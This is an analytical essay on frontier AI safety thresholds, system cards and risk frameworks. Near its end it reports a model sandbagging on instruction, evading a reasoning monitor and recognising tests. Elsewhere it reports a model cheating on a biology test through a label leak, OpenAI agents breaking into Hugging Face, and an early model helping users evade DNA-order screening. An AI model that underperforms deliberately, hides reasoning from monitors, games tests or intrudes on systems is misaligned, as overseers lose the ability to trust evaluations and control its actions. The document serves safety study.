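Some of the strongest evidence came from experiments in which OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, then gave it no further ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and escaped its protections after 29 hours. The experts realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official version. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. But the outside testing firm Irregular saw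 no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the firm's seven hardest challenges.

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by attacking "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. No test score can determine how many systems count as "many", so people have to decide. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

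The safeguards require substantial resources. OpenAI encrypted stored copies of Astra, restricted initial internal access and began monitoring its reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, inside the company and for customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* put the extra computing for this monitoring at 20%.

### Why a crossing tends to be permanent

Let *P*ₙ be the probability that a developer's *n*-th model has a dangerous ability. If the next model is at least as good at every relevant task, it must have the ability whenever its predecessor does, so

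*P*ₙ₊₁ ≥ *P*ₙ

Suppose the developer adds safeguards whenever this probability is above 10%, and estimates it at 30% for one model. Its estimate for a more capable successor can't be below 30%. Only new evidence about the ability, such as a study showing that the first model was harmless, could exempt both models from the safeguards.

The developer also has less reason to look for such evidence once it has built the safeguards. Reusing a filter on another model costs much less than designing one, so accepting the rating is often cheaper than running a study to disprove it. Companies that write a DPIA just in case make a similar calculation. Safety training also makes the rating harder to disprove, because a model that refuses more questions has a higher upper limit on its score.

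In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* said the company would treat the product as High in biology. In September 2026, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two less capable members of the GPT-6 family, although each passed only two of the four thresholds for High. Luna scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all four tests.

A company can still give a weaker model a lower rating than a stronger one. OpenAI released Sol and Luna within three weeks of Astra, but judged that neither met the Critical cyber threshold. On a test using security flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, Sol in 5.5% and Luna in none.

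### Which models have met which thresholds

The table includes seven OpenAI models from 2026. The ratings for the two GPT-6.2 models come from OpenAI's November system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Threshold | Met, or treated as met | Not met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | All seven: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna; GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | None |
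| OpenAI, biology, Critical | None | All seven |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | All seven | None |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | The other four |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | GPT-6.2 Astra | The other six |
| Anthropic, biology, lower threshold | Claude Mythos 5.1 | |
| Anthropic, biology, higher threshold | | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | The company as a whole, in November 2026 | Claude Opus 5, in July 2026 |

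Two of OpenAI's thresholds have a capture rate of 100% in this small population, so those ratings have an entropy of zero. The Critical cyber rating, which three of the seven models received, has an entropy of 0.99 bits, almost the maximum. It may not stay that high, since GPT-6 Sol fell short of Critical in September and its successor met it in November.

Anthropic's lower biology threshold resembles OpenAI's High threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts, which the higher threshold requires.

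Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the one METR examined, a doubling of the pace of progress. In July 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. In an amended securities filing that November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

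A rating based on expected progress comes earlier, which is useful if the safeguards take months to build. But it isn't based on any particular model, so knowing that the company has met the threshold doesn't help a reader judge whether the next Claude model is more dangerous than the last.

Google's ratings are hard to compare with these. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do. The same model could therefore be rated High by OpenAI without meeting Google's threshold. Anthropic has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, when it dropped the category from its policy.

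### The trial with 153 novices

OpenAI's tests for High in biology consist of questions about laboratory work, but a person who gets good answers may still contaminate the samples. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a more direct test, a randomized trial of 153 novices working in a laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

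OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High by July 2025. The trial suggests that models of that period gave novices less practical help than their test scores implied, so the rating may have come too early. If so, the early rating was a result of precaution and not necessarily a mistake, because nobody had the trial's results when OpenAI made the decision.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Suppose that 10% of novices finish the tasks without AI and that each group has about 76 people. If AI doubled the success rate to 20%, the trial would have only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. AI would have to raise the rate to about 27% for that chance to reach 80%. The 10% is invented, but few novices succeed at difficult laboratory work, which makes a difference between groups hard to detect.

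The models have also improved a great deal since then. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change its view that Astra should count as High, but recruiting novices and watching them work takes months. By the time researchers publish their results, developers have usually released stronger models, and a finding that last year's model was harmless isn't enough to justify removing the rating from this year's.

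### What a met threshold still decides

On a favourable reading, the biology thresholds have worked, because OpenAI now applies strong safeguards to every leading model by default. In a test of severe biology requests, the share that OpenAI's models failed to handle safely fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra. The models also became slightly less useful, as the share of harmless biology questions they wrongly refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

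The opposite reading is that a rating every leading model receives no longer helps anyone choose between models or decide which one to examine. The rating may not even have caused the safeguards. In June 2026, after dropping cyber from its list of thresholds, Anthropic released its strongest model in two forms, one with cyber and biology safeguards for general use and one without them for a few trusted partners. OpenAI tightened its internal controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, before it had decided that Astra might be Critical. Both companies evidently had other reasons to protect their models, including the risk of lawsuits and embarrassment.

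The two readings are compatible, because a threshold can be useful as a standing requirement after it has stopped being useful as a flag. But people then need to find out whether the safeguards are good enough, which is harder than finding out whether a model needs them. If each attack attempt succeeds independently at the failure rates of 5.7% and 0.2%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts would have a 99.7% chance of at least one success against the older model and an 18% chance against Astra.

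These percentages are only a rough guide. The test did not include the filters that check Astra's answers in the finished product, and OpenAI bans people who keep trying. OpenAI also argues that a single dangerous answer would not be enough, because an attacker would need help with many steps. But attackers learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be better.

An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra is the best evidence that assessment can still matter after a model meets a threshold. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no clear jump in biological ability, so the test did not change the model's rating. But with the external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused to help users evade the screening meant to catch dangerous orders of genetic material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every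 such request.

Versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered only if the filters had failed. Still, the developer fixed a specific defect before release, and no one has shown that most DPIAs lead to a fix like that. A reader who saw only the biology rating, "High, as before", would not have learned of the defect.

### Comparing successive system cards

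If a permanent rating leads to boilerplate, successive system cards should become more alike, and some of their text does repeat. The Astra card's account of OpenAI's safeguards begins by saying that it summarises an internal report and that leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. The appendix on Sol and Luna contains the same passage with only the models' names changed. Twenty of the first 21 headings after the title in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also appear in the contents of the original card.

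A shared heading is not a fault in itself, because readers need the same tests to compare two models. Some documents also avoid repetition by referring to earlier ones, as a tiered environmental review does. OpenAI's December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for its two predecessors.

System cards have not grown steadily longer either. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview had about 245 pages in April 2026, its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319, and the one for Fable 5.1 had more than 200. That is still a lot to read for each model release, and the order of the contents can matter as much as the length. In the Astra card, the assessment against OpenAI's thresholds begins on page 71. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the biology results in that card start on page 7.

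The cards also contain plenty of new evidence. For Astra, OpenAI retired two biology tests for the Critical level and added three based on unpublished experiments. It had found that early versions of the model could cheat on one of the old tests because a label in the test software revealed that each question had a single right answer. The GPT-6.2 card added, among other things, a test of whether the model could predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics.

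Keeping the old tests would have made the cards easier to compare but less informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on known security flaws, even at the lowest effort, so the test can't show whether the next model is more capable. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had memorized some of the flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

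Nobody seems to have used software to measure the repeated text in system cards, as Dyer and colleagues did for annual reports. These examples suggest that the cards' descriptions of process have become routine, but that the cards still report new results. That is roughly what a reader should want, provided the new results are easy to find.

### Lighter duties for similar models

Developers could reduce repetition further by assessing fewer models in full. OpenAI did not run the Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High threshold. Anthropic judged the risk of misaligned behaviour by Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, a more capable model that it had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 stresses that the model did not advance the company's frontier, though Anthropic still tested it. According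 to the notes *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, Anthropic must publicly discuss how a new model changes the risk analysis only if the model is "significantly more capable" than those in the previous risk report.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a similar rule. It reduces some duties for models similar to ones the developer has already assessed. This could keep the AI Office's 36 evaluators from spending time on minor updates.

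Suppose a developer may treat a new model as similar to an earlier one, and skip a full assessment, if it scores no more than two points higher. If the developer always compares the new model with the previous release, the fifth model in a row to skip the assessment could score ten points above the last one that had it. Developers can prevent this by always comparing a new model with one that had a full assessment.

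A model with similar scores can also have new abilities. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that gains a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate tests even if it does worse on the usual ones. A developer can apply this exception only if it notices the new ability, which is less likely if the model is exempt from testing.

### How specific the frameworks are

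A safety framework is supposed to let outsiders predict what a company will do when its model meets a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%.

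Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to keep discretion over important steps, such as pausing development. Some weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without clearly justifying the change.

The grades involve judgement, and one of the graders had helped to propose the standard they used. A low score does not prove that a company behaves badly, since the company may do more than its framework promises. Several frameworks have changed since 2025. But the finding about acceptable risk matters a great deal now that the leading models meet the lower thresholds, because a company that has not said how much risk it will accept can call almost any safeguard sufficient.

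#### A common unit for thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want to make thresholds comparable by converting them into expected harm. For each type of attack *j*, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success:

*E*[*H*ⱼ] = *N*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ

The extra harm from a model is this figure with AI minus the figure without it, added up over all types of attack. The total is then multiplied by a number that reflects how widely the model is available. That number is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's service and lower if only vetted customers have access. It can be higher if anyone can download the model.

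This makes the choice of safeguards part of the calculation, so a company could show what it gains by restricting access. It also shows how easy it is to set a threshold that almost every model meets. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for the world's cyber losses without AI. If a regulator set the limit at $1 billion of extra harm a year, the figure in California's definition of a catastrophe, a model would meet it by increasing those losses by 0.2%. Almost any good programming assistant might do that. If only vetted customers had access and the multiplier were 0.1, a model would have to be capable of increasing losses by 2% to meet the same limit.

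California's figure is for a single incident, and the $500 billion could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose many of their other inputs by judgement, to illustrate the method. For biology, they found too little evidence to propose any number, although companies have been applying biology thresholds for over a year. They had more success with AI research, where they propose measuring the rate of progress and checking whether a new model breaks the earlier trend.

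#### Baselines that move with competitors

OpenAI's framework takes into account "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds when other companies' models already exist. A good argument for this is that if anyone can download an equally dangerous model, withholding a second one prevents little harm, and the company that withholds it may lose customers to a careless competitor.

Stelling and colleagues object that companies that measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself 10% more risk than its rival's latest. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times its starting level. NEPA's old rule on exclusions addressed the same problem with the word "cumulatively".

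With a fixed baseline, a competitor's release does not change the standard. Google's cyber threshold, for example, compares the harm from a model with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. A company could use such a baseline to decide whether a model meets the threshold and report the marginal risk separately. Readers would then know whether the company considered its model safe or only no worse than other models.

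### What carries over from environmental and privacy assessments

Culhane found that many forecasts in impact statements were too vague to be wrong, and the phrase "as appropriate" in AI companies' frameworks protects the companies in the same way. California's law gives them more reason to be vague, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A promise to run a specific test within 30 days is much easier to break than a promise of suitable testing.

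The research on self-assessment also applies to AI developers. People who write DPIAs rate them more highly than regulators do, and the agencies in the Longhorn case could adjust their model of the pipeline until the risk looked acceptable. A developer that chooses its own tests and thresholds can adjust them in the same way, though OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical shows that companies do not always do so. Outside reviewers such as METR can catch some errors, but only in what the company lets them see.

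AI companies have less reason than pipeline companies to redesign a product to fall below a threshold. In the example of the project that scored 8, the developer could halve the risk and still sell the same product. An AI company would often have to make its model worse at programming or biology, which customers pay for. It is more likely to accept the rating and add safeguards, so thresholds will probably improve safeguards more than they limit models' abilities.

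The findings about inexperience and heavy caseloads apply poorly to AI companies. Unlike the EU institutions that seldom wrote a DPIA, OpenAI and Anthropic employ specialists who assess new models every few months, so lack of practice would not be a convincing excuse for weak reports. The companies also publish far fewer documents than a data protection authority could receive. Time is scarcer than experience, however. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

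Studies that compare predictions with outcomes are harder to apply to AI models than to dams, where a surveyor can return after ten years and measure the river. If a model does not cause a catastrophe, the safeguards may have worked, the model may never have been dangerous, or nobody may have tried to cause one. Researchers can check smaller predictions much sooner, such as how often users get past the filters, and they would have to, because models change so quickly.

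A language model can also behave differently during a test. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, software that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same software flagged nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably.

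GPT-6.2 Astra did this on instruction, and the experiment does not show that it has ever hidden an ability on its own. But a threshold based on test scores assumes that the model tried to do well. According to the passages that Mowshowitz summarised, Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Environmental and privacy assessors have had to worry about assessments that are written carelessly or never read, but their methods offer little help when the subject can recognise a test.
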